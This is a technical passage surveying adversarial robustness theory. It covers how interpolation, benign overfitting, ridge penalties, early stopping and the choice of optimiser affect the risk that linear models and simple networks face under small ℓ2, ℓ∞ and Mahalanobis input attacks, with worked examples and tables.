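Stopping short of an exact fit can improve robustness even without noise. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser and colleagues compare the minimum-norm solution with ridge regression on noiseless targets, using independent Gaussian features with variance 1 and true weights θ of length 1. Their ℓ2 attacker may move an input only at right angles to θ. This leaves the correct answer θ·x unchanged, so the true weights have an adversarial risk of zero.

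With fewer examples than features, the minimum-norm solution recovers only part of θ and also puts weight in directions orthogonal to θ. Let a be the shortfall along θ and b the length of the orthogonal part. The ordinary risk is a² + b², and the adversarial risk is

a² + (1 + r²)b² + 2√(2/π) · r · b · √(a² + b²).

The shortfall a helps the attacker only if b is also positive. Under attack, orthogonal weight therefore increases the risk more than a shortfall of the same size does, whereas the two increase the ordinary risk equally.

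For four features per example and an attack radius of 0.4, the paper's asymptotic formulas give the following values.

| Model | a² | b² | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm solution | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Zero weights | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At this penalty, ridge regression roughly halves the weights of the minimum-norm solution. The recovered part of θ falls from 0.25 to 0.125, which raises a² by about a third. Halving the orthogonal weights cuts their squared length b² by almost three quarters. Together, these changes make ordinary predictions less accurate but lower the adversarial risk by about 6%. Under attack, the exact fit does slightly worse than a model that always outputs zero.

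Donhauser and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 examples at this radius, once with noise of variance 0.2 and once with none. The results closely matched the theory. In both cases, ridge regression with the best penalty had a lower adversarial risk than the exact fit, even with many more features than examples. The best penalty grew with the ratio of features to examples. The researchers chose this penalty using the true risk, which a user would have to estimate, for instance by cross-validation. Stopping gradient descent early can substitute for the penalty.

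Donhauser and colleagues found a similar effect in classification, with logistic regression trained on ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.1. The data had 1,000 examples and 8,000 features, of which only the first determined the class. Once the model classified every attacked training example correctly, lowering the ridge penalty further raised both its ordinary and its adversarial error. Attacks of this size can move about 8% of the training examples across the true boundary, which amounts to label noise. They therefore repeated the experiment with attacks that cannot cross the boundary, and the effect remained. They conjecture that the penalty leads to a sparser classifier, whose ℓ1 norm is smaller relative to its ℓ2 norm.

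### Benign overfitting

A model that fits noisy data exactly can still predict almost perfectly, which researchers call benign overfitting. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that benign overfitting in linear regression comes with an adversarial risk that grows without limit.

Benign overfitting requires inputs with a few high-variance directions and a very large number of low-variance ones, known as the tail. Suppose one feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and 100,000 other features have variance 0.001 and no effect on the target. The tail's total variance is then T = 100. There are 1,000 training examples, and the noise has variance 1.

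The tail of each training input has a squared length of about 100 and is nearly orthogonal to the other tails, so the model can fit each noise term with a small multiple of that input's own tail. The resulting weights have a total squared length of about nσ²/T = 10. They add only about 0.01 to the expected squared error on new inputs, because a new input's tail is nearly orthogonal to all the training tails. But an attacker can move the input in the direction of these weights. At radius 0.5, about a twentieth of the length of a typical input, this adds at least 2.5 to the expected squared error.

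More data can widen the gap. With 10,000 examples, 10 million tail features and the same total tail variance, the error that fitted noise causes on ordinary inputs falls to about 0.001, while the squared length of the noise weights rises to about 100.

For the general theorem, let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions and θ_i the true weight in direction i. The tail begins after the first k directions, where k is the smallest number for which the remaining total variance T is at least a constant times n·v_{k+1}. Hao and Zhang require four quantities to go to zero as n grows:

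- k/n, so that there are few strong directions compared with examples
- n/N, where N = T²/(v_{k+1}² + v_{k+2}² + …) measures how many directions the tail effectively has
- the sum of v_iθ_i² over the tail, which is the part of the signal that lies there
- (T/n)² times the sum of θ_i²/v_i over the strong directions, which limits how much the fit shrinks the true signal.

Under these conditions, the ordinary risk, measured against the noiseless answer, goes to zero. For an ℓ2 attack of radius r, the adversarial risk is at least a constant times r²nσ²/T, so it goes to infinity whenever the noise variance σ² is large compared with T/n.

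Without noise this growth disappears, because the minimum-norm solution is then a projection of θ and so cannot be longer than θ. This is compatible with the finding by Donhauser and colleagues that an exact fit to clean data raises adversarial risk only by a limited amount.

### What ridge regression can and cannot repair

Ridge regression helps a great deal in the case with 1,000 examples. A penalty of λ = 0.2 reduces the squared length of the weights from about 11 to 1.8, while the ordinary risk rises from about 0.02 to 0.055. The increase in risk is small because a single strong feature carries all the signal, so the penalty can suppress the tail without losing much of the signal.

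Hao and Zhang prove a less favourable result for data without such a clear division. They add the conditions that the variances and the true weights both fall off slowly and that the noise is not too large. For every penalty λ > 0, the sum

(ordinary risk of ridge) / (‖θ‖₂² × ordinary risk of the exact fit) + (adversarial risk of ridge) / r²

then goes to infinity. If θ has a fixed length, any penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded must make the ordinary risk fall more slowly than that of the exact fit, by a factor that grows without limit. This is weaker than saying that both risks cannot be small. The ordinary risk of the exact fit itself goes to zero, so the theorem leaves room for a ridge solution whose ordinary risk also goes to zero, only more slowly, and whose adversarial risk stays bounded.

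In one example, the variances fall roughly as 1/i and the noise has variance n^(−1/4). T is then close to √n, so the lower bound on the adversarial risk of the exact fit grows only as n^(1/4). Increasing n from 10,000 to 100 million raises the bound by a factor of ten.

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) reach a more favourable conclusion for classifiers in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*. They prove that adversarial training can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible ordinary and adversarial risk if the attacks are moderate. Hao and Zhang read this as a low-noise result and therefore consider it consistent with their own theorem.

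Hao and Zhang extend their result to very wide two-layer ReLU networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the parameters stay close to their starting values. A first-order approximation around those values is linear in the parameters, so gradient descent again finds a minimum-norm solution. For high-dimensional inputs with a suitable tail, they prove that the ordinary risk again vanishes while the adversarial risk diverges. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) also proves that the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm solution can diverge in this regime. The adversarial risk can also diverge under gradient flow once the training time exceeds n^(1 + 6/d), where d is the input dimension.

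### Exact fits other than the minimum-norm solution

These results leave open whether a different exact fit to noisy data could resist attacks better. Peng and Yang (2026) address this question for any method, linear or not, in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. They assume a smooth true function, inputs spread over a d-dimensional unit cube, and Gaussian noise.

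Their argument, which does not involve weights, is that an attacker can move a test input onto any training point within reach. An exact fit must output the noisy target there, so its error includes the noise at that point. When several training points are within reach, the attacker can pick the one with the largest noise. The number within reach is of the order of n·r^d. While this number is small, exact fitting adds a term of the same order to the lowest achievable adversarial risk. Once the number reaches about 1, the risk no longer goes to zero. When it exceeds a constant times log n, the risk grows as log(n·r^d), and a model that always outputs zero eventually does better than an exact fit. At a fixed radius, more training data therefore makes every exact fit easier to attack.

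A near-exact fit has the same weakness if its errors on the training points are smaller than a fixed multiple of the noise level. The extra loss of robustness disappears when the model is allowed errors of up to a large enough multiple of √(log n). The largest of n Gaussian noise terms is also of this order, so such a model doesn't have to fit even the most extreme noise.

Peng and Yang compared several methods on one-dimensional data. In one case, the true function was x³ − x on [−2, 2], with 80 training examples and noise of variance 0.5. The table gives the median squared error against the true function over 100 repetitions.

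| Method | No attack | Attack radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, moved to within about 0.9 of each target | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, moved to within 0.3 of each target | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Exact fit with a singular kernel | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer ReLU network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods differ only at the training points, so their errors without an attack are identical. The singular-kernel method fits every target exactly but returns quickly to a smooth curve between them. It predicts nearly as well as local polynomial regression until an attacker moves the inputs. The ReLU network has the smallest parameters of any such network that fits the data, but it has the highest error in both columns.

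This argument applies less when the inputs have many dimensions. The adversarial risk of an exact fit stops converging at a radius of order n^(−1/d). For a million examples in 100 dimensions, this is about 0.87 in a cube with side 1. In such a space, an attacker limited to small changes will rarely have a training point within reach, but could still exploit the large weights that Hao and Zhang describe.

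## Linear regression: robustness along the training path and early stopping

Early stopping means ending gradient descent before the training loss reaches its minimum. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces the idea to applied mathematics in the 1970s and to neural network training in 1989. With noisy data, stopping early leaves part of the noise unfitted, which avoids some of the extra weight that makes an exact fit easy to attack.

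Scetbon and Dohmatob show that early stopping can improve robustness even when there is no noise to fit. They assume unlimited data, so that training to the end recovers the true weights exactly, and study how robust the model is at each point before then. Only one weight vector fits such data perfectly, so the implicit regularisation comes from the order in which gradient descent learns the true weights.

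### The path from zero to the true weights

The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The targets are w₀·x plus noise, where w₀ is the vector of true weights (written θ in the previous section). With unlimited data the noise averages out and has no effect on training. Gradient flow from zero then follows

w(t) = (I − exp(−tΣ))w₀.

By time t, the model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−vt) of the true weight along a principal direction in which the inputs have variance v. At t = 3, this fraction is 95% for a direction with variance 1 but only 3% for a direction with variance 0.01.

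The ordinary risk R equals (w − w₀)·Σ(w − w₀). For Gaussian inputs, as noted earlier, the adversarial risk at radius r is exactly

R + r²‖w‖∗² + 2c · r · √R · ‖w‖∗, where c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

Under an ℓ2 attack, training lowers R and raises ‖w‖₂, so the lowest adversarial risk may lie partway along the path.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 0.01, and the true weights are (1, 1). The second feature accounts for about 1% of the variance of the noiseless target but half the squared length of the weight vector. Gradient flow learns its weight 100 times more slowly than the first feature's. The table gives the risks for an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5, calculated from the formulas above.

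| Model | Weights | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | (0, 0) | 1.010 | 1.010 |
| Stopped at t = 2.7 | (0.93, 0.03) | 0.014 | 0.320 |
| Stopped at t = 15.6 | (1.00, 0.14) | 0.007 | 0.332 |
| End of training | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.500 |
| Best linear model | (0.94, 0.14) | 0.011 | 0.316 |

Stopping at t = 2.7 cuts the adversarial risk by more than a third compared with training to the end, bringing it within about 1% of the best linear model's. This works because the model has by then learned almost all of the first feature's weight but almost none of the second's, which would improve accuracy only a little and make the model much more sensitive.

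### When training to the end is optimal

If an ℓ2 attack is small enough, there is no reason to stop. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, prove that the true weights have the lowest adversarial risk of any linear model up to the radius

r₁ = c‖w₀‖₂ / √(w₀·Σ⁻¹w₀).

The cross term, 2c · r · √R · ‖w‖∗, explains why. A small move u away from w₀ that shortens the weights lowers the second term of the risk by about 2r²|w₀·u|, but it also creates an error, which raises the cross term by about 2cr‖w₀‖₂√(u·Σu). Both changes are proportional to the size of the move, but the decrease scales with r² and the increase only with r, so at small radii the increase is larger in every direction. The kink in the adversarial training loss, which lets adversarial training keep an exact fit at small radii, has the same origin.

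A similar comparison around zero weights gives a second radius,

r₂ = ‖Σw₀‖₂ / (c√(w₀·Σw₀)),

at and above which the best linear model outputs zero for every input. These local comparisons are enough because, as Xing and colleagues show, the risk is convex for ℓ2 attacks. In the two-feature example, r₁ is 0.11 and r₂ is 1.25. The first is small because the second feature has a large true weight and a low variance, so the model can give up that weight at little cost in accuracy.

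Beyond r₁, training to the end is no longer optimal, and Scetbon and Dohmatob show that it can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. The true weights have an adversarial risk of r²‖w₀‖₂², which grows with the radius, while zero weights have a risk of w₀·Σw₀ at every radius.

When all features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the thresholds are c ≈ 0.80 and 1/c ≈ 1.25. Between them, the best linear model is a scaled-down copy of w₀. In this case gradient flow follows w(t) = (1 − e^(−t))w₀, so it passes through every such copy, and stopping at the best time gives exactly the lowest possible adversarial risk. The values in the table come from the closed-form solution of Xing and colleagues, with ‖w₀‖₂ = 1.

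| Attack radius | Share of w₀ to keep | Stopping time | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk when stopped | Adversarial risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.40 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

These radii can be tiny compared with the inputs. With 10,000 features of variance 1, a typical input has length 100, yet an attack of length 1.25 is enough to make zero weights the best choice. This is because the target depends on only one direction of the input, and the attacker can put the whole perturbation along that direction.

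The table also shows that when all variances are equal, stopping partway lowers the adversarial risk by at most about 10% compared with the better of no training and full training. Larger gains come from unequal variances. Scetbon and Dohmatob illustrate this with variances that fall as a power of the feature's rank, random true weights and an attack radius of 1/√d. If the kth variance is 1/k², the lowest possible adversarial risk falls roughly as 1/√d as features are added. Multiplying all the true weights by any single number gives a risk that does not shrink as features are added. Early-stopped gradient flow stays within a constant factor of the lowest possible risk because it learns the high-variance directions first.

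### Stopping time as a ridge penalty

That constant factor is 1.6862, and it holds for every covariance matrix, every w₀ and every ℓ2 radius. The proof goes through ridge regression. Xing and colleagues show that the best linear model against an ℓ2 attack is always a ridge solution,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σw₀,

for some penalty λ between zero and infinity. To see why, consider the gradient of the adversarial risk. The ordinary risk contributes a multiple of Σ(w − w₀), and the squared length of the weights contributes a multiple of w. The cross term contributes a combination of the same two vectors. Where the total is zero, Σ(w − w₀) + λw = 0 for some λ, and solving for w gives the ridge formula. The penalty depends on the radius, the covariance and the true weights. In the two-feature example it is about 0.064.

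In a direction with variance v, ridge regression keeps a share v/(v + λ) of the true weight, while gradient flow keeps 1 − e^(−vt). No single stopping time makes the two equal in every direction. Ali and colleagues show that they stay close when t = 1/λ. With z = vt, the ridge share becomes z/(1 + z), and two inequalities hold for all z ≥ 0:

e^(−z) ≤ 1/(1 + z) and 1 − e^(−z) ≤ 1.2985 · z/(1 + z).

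The first inequality implies that gradient flow is at least as close to the true weight as ridge regression in every direction, so its ordinary risk is no higher. The second implies that its weight vector is at most 1.2985 times as long. A longer weight vector has the same effect on the adversarial risk as a larger attack radius, and multiplying the radius by 1.2985 multiplies that risk by at most 1.2985², which rounds up to 1.6862. The linear model with the lowest adversarial risk is a ridge solution with some penalty λ, so stopping gradient flow at t = 1/λ gives at most 1.6862 times that lowest risk.

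This is a worst-case bound, and the actual loss can be much smaller. In the two-feature example, stopping at time 1/λ, about 15.6, gives an adversarial risk about 5% above the optimum. The best stopping time is much earlier, at 2.7. In Scetbon and Dohmatob's plots for two features with randomly drawn variances and weights, the best risk on the path coincided with the optimum.

The connection also has an exact form. Ali and colleagues prove that every point on the path solves a ridge-like problem in which a direction with variance v has penalty v/(e^(vt) − 1). At t = 2.7 in the example, the penalty is 0.07 for the first feature and 0.37 for the second, whereas the best ridge solution uses 0.064 for both. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) extends the exact connection to gradient descent with arbitrary learning rates.

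### Attacks that weight the features differently

The guarantee depends on the attack being Euclidean. Scetbon and Dohmatob give a two-feature counterexample in which the attacker can change one feature much more easily than the other. They measure the attack by ‖δ‖_B = √(δ·Bδ), known as a Mahalanobis norm, and choose

Σ = I, B = diag(1/m, m), w₀ = (1/√m, 1).

For m = 100, the true weights are (0.1, 1). At radius 1, an attack that changes only one feature can shift the first by up to 10 or the second by up to 0.1. The dual norm is ‖w‖∗ = √(100w₁² + w₂²/100).

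Both features have variance 1, so gradient flow learns them at the same rate, and every point on its path has the form a(0.1, 1) with a between 0 and 1. At such a point R = 1.01(1 − a)² and ‖w‖∗² = 1.01a². The adversarial risk is

1.01 × [(1 − a)² + a² + 2c · a(1 − a)].

It is lowest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1.01 × (1 + c)/2, or about 0.91.

Now take the weights (0, 1), which ignore the first feature. The ordinary risk is 0.1² = 0.01. The squared dual norm is 1/100 = 0.01, and the cross term is 2c × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.016. The total is about 0.036, which is 25 times lower than the best point on the path. (Both figures are calculations from the risk formula, not numbers that Scetbon and Dohmatob report.)

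The first feature accounts for 1% of the variance of the noiseless target but 99% of the squared dual norm of the true weights. A robust model should drop it and keep the second feature, but gradient flow always keeps their weights in the same proportion. As m grows, the lowest risk on the path at radius 1 approaches 0.90, while the risk of (0, 1) falls as 3.6/m. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that the ratio of the lowest risk on the path to the optimal risk goes to infinity at any fixed radius.

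They also construct a case in which gradient descent falls arbitrarily far short under ℓ∞ attacks. A simpler example with 10,001 uncorrelated features of variance 1 shows why. One feature has a true weight of 1 and the others have true weights of 0.002. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, by the formula, every point on the path after the start has a higher risk than zero weights, which have a risk of 1.04. A model that uses only the strong feature has a risk of about 0.08. The weak features account for 4% of the target's variance but 95% of the true weights' ℓ1 norm, and gradient flow learns them as fast as it learns the strong one.

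If all the true weights are the same size, there are no weak features to drop. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that if the features are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, some point on the training path is within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum for ℓ∞ attacks.

### Rescaling the data to suit the attack

Gradient descent can handle Mahalanobis attacks if the user transforms the inputs first. Scetbon and Dohmatob's variant, GD+, trains on Mx instead of x, for some invertible matrix M, and then converts the weights back to the original features. With M = B^(1/2), an attack δ on the original input becomes an attack of Euclidean length ‖δ‖_B on the transformed one. The ℓ2 result then applies, so at some stopping time the model's adversarial risk is within a factor of 1.6862 of the best linear model's.

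In the example with m = 100, the transformation multiplies the first feature by 0.1 and the second by 10. Their variances become 0.01 and 100, so gradient flow learns the second feature 10,000 times as fast as the first. At t = 0.05 it has learned 99.3% of the second true weight and 0.05% of the first, and its adversarial risk is about 0.036. Training on the original features with separate learning rates of 0.01 and 100 would have the same effect.

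The repair is less useful for other norms, because no linear transformation turns an ℓ∞ attack into a Euclidean one. For a general norm, Scetbon and Dohmatob prove a factor of 1.6862κ², where κ measures how far the transformed attack is from Euclidean. For an ℓ∞ attack on untransformed data, κ² equals the number of features, so the bound is almost uninformative with 10,000 features.

Scetbon and Dohmatob obtain a much better factor, 1.1124, for any ℓp attack on uncorrelated features. However, in the proof they choose the learning rates so that every feature reaches its most robust weight at the same moment, which requires knowing the robust weights in advance. In their experiment, they found these weights by a grid search, then derived M from them. The result shows that a suitable rescaling exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one.

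### Computing robust weights directly

Scetbon and Dohmatob therefore propose a method that does not depend on the training path. It replaces the adversarial risk with the simpler quantity

(√R + r‖w‖∗)².

The replacement differs from the true adversarial risk only in the cross term, where the coefficient is 2 instead of 2c. It is never smaller than the true adversarial risk and at most 2/(1 + c) ≈ 1.1124 times as large, with the largest ratio when √R and r‖w‖∗ are equal. Minimising the replacement therefore gives an adversarial risk at most about 11% above the optimum, for any attack norm. Because √R + r‖w‖∗ is convex, this minimisation is manageable.

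With finite data, the method first estimates w₀ and Σ from the training examples, then minimises the replacement using those estimates. The guarantee keeps the factor of 1.1124 and adds an error term that vanishes as the estimates improve. Prior knowledge can help with the estimation. For example, if only a few true weights are non-zero, a lasso-type method can estimate them from fewer examples than there are features.

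The second stage is especially simple for ℓ∞ attacks on uncorrelated features. It shrinks each estimated weight towards zero by an amount proportional to r divided by the feature's variance, and sets weights smaller than that amount to zero. Held-out data determine the constant of proportionality. In the example with 10,000 weak features, this can remove all of them and keep the strong one.

Scetbon and Dohmatob tested the method under ℓ∞ attacks on simulated data with 200 features, ten of which had non-zero true weights. The adversarial risk fell as the number of training examples grew. For ℓ2 attacks, they compared the method with an earlier two-stage method by Xing and colleagues, which inserts the estimates into the ridge formula, and the two performed similarly.

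Estimating robust weights can be harder than estimating the true weights. Without noise, ordinary least squares recovers w₀ exactly once there are enough examples. The robust weights depend on Σ, which a finite sample can only approximate. Xing and colleagues prove that no method can recover the robust weights exactly in general, even without noise. For true weights of bounded length, the worst-case squared error is at least of order d/n. Additional inputs without targets help because they improve the estimate of Σ.

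### Choosing a stopping time with finite data

The best stopping time also depends on Σ, w₀, and the attack norm and radius. In practice w₀ is unknown, since it is what training is meant to recover. Choosing the stopping time for the wrong radius can also raise adversarial risk. With uncorrelated features of variance 1, the best stopping time for an ℓ2 attack of radius 1 is 0.69. If the attack instead has radius 0.5, the model stopped at 0.69 has an adversarial risk of 0.51, twice that of the fully trained model. Without knowing w₀ or Σ, a user can apply the worst-case error formula to held-out examples during training and stop where the average is lowest, but must still fix the attack norm and radius.

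The assumption of unlimited data also rules out overfitting, so the harm from training to the end comes entirely from true weights that are large relative to the attack. With finite data, the model can also put weight on noise, and stopping early limits this too. The two inequalities of Ali and colleagues hold for any training set and imply that the weights at time t are between 1 and 1.2985 times as long as those of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. In the previous section's benign overfitting example, a ridge penalty of 0.2 reduced the squared length of the weights from about 11 to 1.8, so stopping gradient flow at t = 5 would leave a squared length of at most about 3.

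Ali and colleagues study finite, noisy data without an attacker. They prove that, after training for any time t, the expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.6862 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the largest ratio was 1.22. With the best stopping time and the best λ, the errors differed by only 0.4%.

A result that covers finite data, noise and attacks together comes from *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*. It concerns Euclidean attacks on ReLU networks in the NTK regime. With a suitable stopping time, gradient flow reaches an adversarial risk of order

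r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)),

where s measures the smoothness of the true function. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor for all functions of that smoothness. The first term remains even with unlimited data, because the attacker can move an input to a place where the true function has a different value. The second is the usual cost of learning from n noisy examples, and it is the same as without an attacker. For these networks, stopping at the right time therefore avoids the divergence that occurs when the same training continues for too long.

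## How the choice of optimiser decides which attacks a model resists

Gradient descent started from zero finds the linear regression model that best resists ℓ2 attacks among those that fit the training data exactly, but this model can do badly against ℓ∞ attacks. Other optimisers can suit other attacks. The clearest theorem on this is for linear classification of separable data, where Faghri and colleagues prove that each method in the steepest descent family converges to the classifier most robust to one type of attack, without adversarial training.

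### From the optimiser's norm to the attacker's norm

At each step, steepest descent looks for the change in the weights that lowers the loss fastest among all changes of a given size. The norm that measures this size determines the method:

- With the ℓ2 norm, the best change points directly against the gradient, which gives gradient descent.
- With the ℓ∞ norm, every weight can move by the full amount at once. The best change moves them all equally far, each in the direction that lowers the loss. This is sign gradient descent.
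- With the ℓ1 norm, the best change moves only the weight with the largest gradient. This is coordinate descent.

An attacker solves the same problem for the input instead of the weights.

The proof by Faghri and colleagues combines two older results. The first, mentioned earlier, comes from a 2009 book on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. Among linear classifiers whose outputs have the same fixed scale, the most robust has the smallest dual norm, ‖w‖∗. Equivalently, it has the largest ratio of the smallest y(w·x) to ‖w‖∗.

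The other result is a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about the exponential loss, e^(−y(w·x)). Steepest descent in a given norm converges to the largest possible ratio of the smallest y(w·x) to that norm of the weights. This holds for any separable dataset and any starting point if the steps are small enough.

A short argument shows why this happens when the steps are very small. Let L be the total loss and γ the largest value of the ratio, achieved by some weight vector u of norm 1. Moving the weights along u raises every y(w·x) by at least γ per unit of distance, so log(1/L) rises by at least γ too. Steepest descent lowers the loss at least as fast as moving along u, so after the weights have travelled a distance s, log(1/L) has risen by at least γs. The smallest y(w·x) is at least log(1/L), because no single example's loss exceeds the total, and the norm of the weights has grown by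 at most s. As s goes to infinity, the effect of the starting point becomes negligible and the ratio approaches γ.

With the squared loss, the weights move only a finite distance, so their starting point and path can still affect the result. The theorem therefore does not extend to regression.

Steepest descent in a norm tends to find weights that are small in that norm, and such weights protect against attacks whose size is measured in the dual norm.

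| Optimiser | Norm of the steps and weights | Attack it resists best |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Sign gradient descent | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |

Suppose the training set consists of an input x with label +1 and −x with label −1. The first feature of x is 10, and the other 100 are each 1. Gradient descent from zero makes the weights proportional to x, sign gradient descent makes them all equal, and coordinate descent uses only the first feature. The next table gives the smallest attack that changes the prediction at either training point.

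| Optimiser | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.8 | 14.1 | 20 |
| Sign gradient descent | 1.1 | 10.9 | 110 |
| Coordinate descent | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each method has the highest value in the column for its own attack. All three classify the training data perfectly, but the largest radius tolerated is about nine times the smallest for ℓ∞ attacks and about eleven times for ℓ1 attacks.

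### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the training inputs. In the example, coordinate descent ignores 100 features because another is stronger. If that stronger feature separated the classes only by chance in a small training set, the classifier would be robust at the training points but misclassify many new inputs.

The theorem also describes the limit of training, which can take many steps to approach. As noted earlier, the gap between the direction of gradient descent's weights and its limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. The theorem also leaves out the constant term b that many linear classifiers add to w·x. To account for this term, Faghri and colleagues suggest either adding a feature that always equals 1 or subtracting the mean from the data.

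An explicit penalty can produce the same classifiers. If the loss includes λ‖w‖, the solution converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin in that norm as λ goes to zero. Adversarial training is harder to use because the user must choose an attack radius in advance. In Faghri and colleagues' experiments with linear models, adversarial training found the most robust classifier only when the radius was exactly the largest that any classifier could tolerate, whereas the penalty only had to be small enough.

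Faghri and colleagues tested the pairings on synthetic, separable data with more features than examples. They attacked each trained classifier and recorded the largest radius that caused no errors. For each attack norm, one optimiser and one penalty reached the best possible radius, and their advantage over the other methods grew with the number of features per example. (One sentence in the paper pairs coordinate descent with ℓ2 attacks, but this contradicts the paper's own corollary, which pairs ℓ2 with gradient descent.)

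### How convolution changes the match

The result depends on the architecture as well as the optimiser. Gradient descent still leads to the largest ℓ2 margin in fully connected linear networks with several layers, but not in convolutional networks, even linear ones.

In one two-layer network, the first layer slides a filter across the input, wrapping around at the edges, and the second takes a weighted sum of the results. Together they compute w·x, where w is the convolution of the two layers' weights. The Fourier transform, which describes a vector as a sum of waves, turns this convolution into multiplication, so each Fourier coefficient of w is the product of the matching coefficients in the two layers.

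Gradient descent favours parameters with a small total squared length across both layers. If two numbers have the product c, the smallest possible sum of their squares is 2|c|. For parameters that produce a given w, the smallest total squared length is therefore twice the sum of the absolute values of w's Fourier coefficients. In a separate 2018 paper on linear convolutional networks, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier for which this sum is smallest. The proof covers almost all separable datasets, under conditions on the step size and on convergence.

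By the dual-norm argument, such a network is maximally robust to attacks in which the largest Fourier coefficient of the change is limited. These attacks differ greatly from ℓ2 attacks. In an input with 10,000 pixels, changing one pixel by 1 and changing every pixel by 0.01 both have an ℓ2 norm of 1. The single-pixel change spreads evenly over all frequencies, so each coefficient has size 0.01. The uniform change has a single nonzero coefficient of size 1, so it is 100 times as large when measured by its largest Fourier coefficient.

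With more than two convolutional layers, gradient descent favours classifiers that use even fewer frequencies, but the theorem guarantees only that it converges to a point satisfying first-order conditions. In experiments with two layers, the network approached the most robust classifier slowly, and a small gap remained. Faghri and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to limited training time.

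They also turned the theory into an attack on image classifiers. The attack changes each frequency by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss, and it can be limited to high or low frequencies. They tested it against defences from the public leaderboard RobustBench on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 20/255, where the changes are still hard to see, nearly every prediction was wrong. Networks trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks tolerated about the same radius as networks trained to handle ordinary corruptions without adversarial training. On a network with standard training, an attack limited to low frequencies needed a radius of 50/255 to succeed, compared with 8/255 for the other attacks. These networks are deep and nonlinear, and many had special training, so the experiment does not test the theorem about linear convolutional networks.

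In his thesis, *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Faghri (2022) observes that training mechanisms give maximal robustness to kinds of input changes that researchers rarely use in attacks. In linear classification, for instance, the theorem says that coordinate descent, not gradient descent, gives maximal robustness to the common ℓ∞ attack.

### SGD and adaptive methods on image classifiers

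Sign gradient descent is relevant to deep learning because it is a simplified version of Adam and RMSProp, two popular optimisers. These adaptive methods divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If the estimate uses only the current gradient, the division leaves just the sign. According to *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Zhang and others proved in 2024 that Adam itself converges to the linear classifier with the smallest ℓ∞ norm on separable data. The linear theory therefore predicts that Adam protects best against ℓ1 attacks, while ordinary gradient descent protects best against ℓ2 attacks.

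In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared Adam and RMSProp with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples. They trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets, without adversarial training, weight penalties or batch normalisation. For each optimiser, they tried a wide range of learning rates and kept the model with the best validation accuracy. They measured its accuracy on the original test images and on images altered by random noise, ℓ2 attacks or ℓ∞ attacks.

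The table gives the accuracy in per cent on three of the datasets, averaged over three training runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Imagenette contains larger photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Test images | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.2 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ attack, radius 2/255 | 21.3 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
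| SVHN | Original | 96.1 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.2 | 63.6 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞ attack, radius 2/255 | 49.8 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| Imagenette | Original | 89.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Imagenette | Random noise, variance 0.05 | 67.2 | 29.1 | 28.3 |
| Imagenette | ℓ2 attack, radius 1 | 44.1 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Imagenette | ℓ∞ attack, radius 2/255 | 14.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

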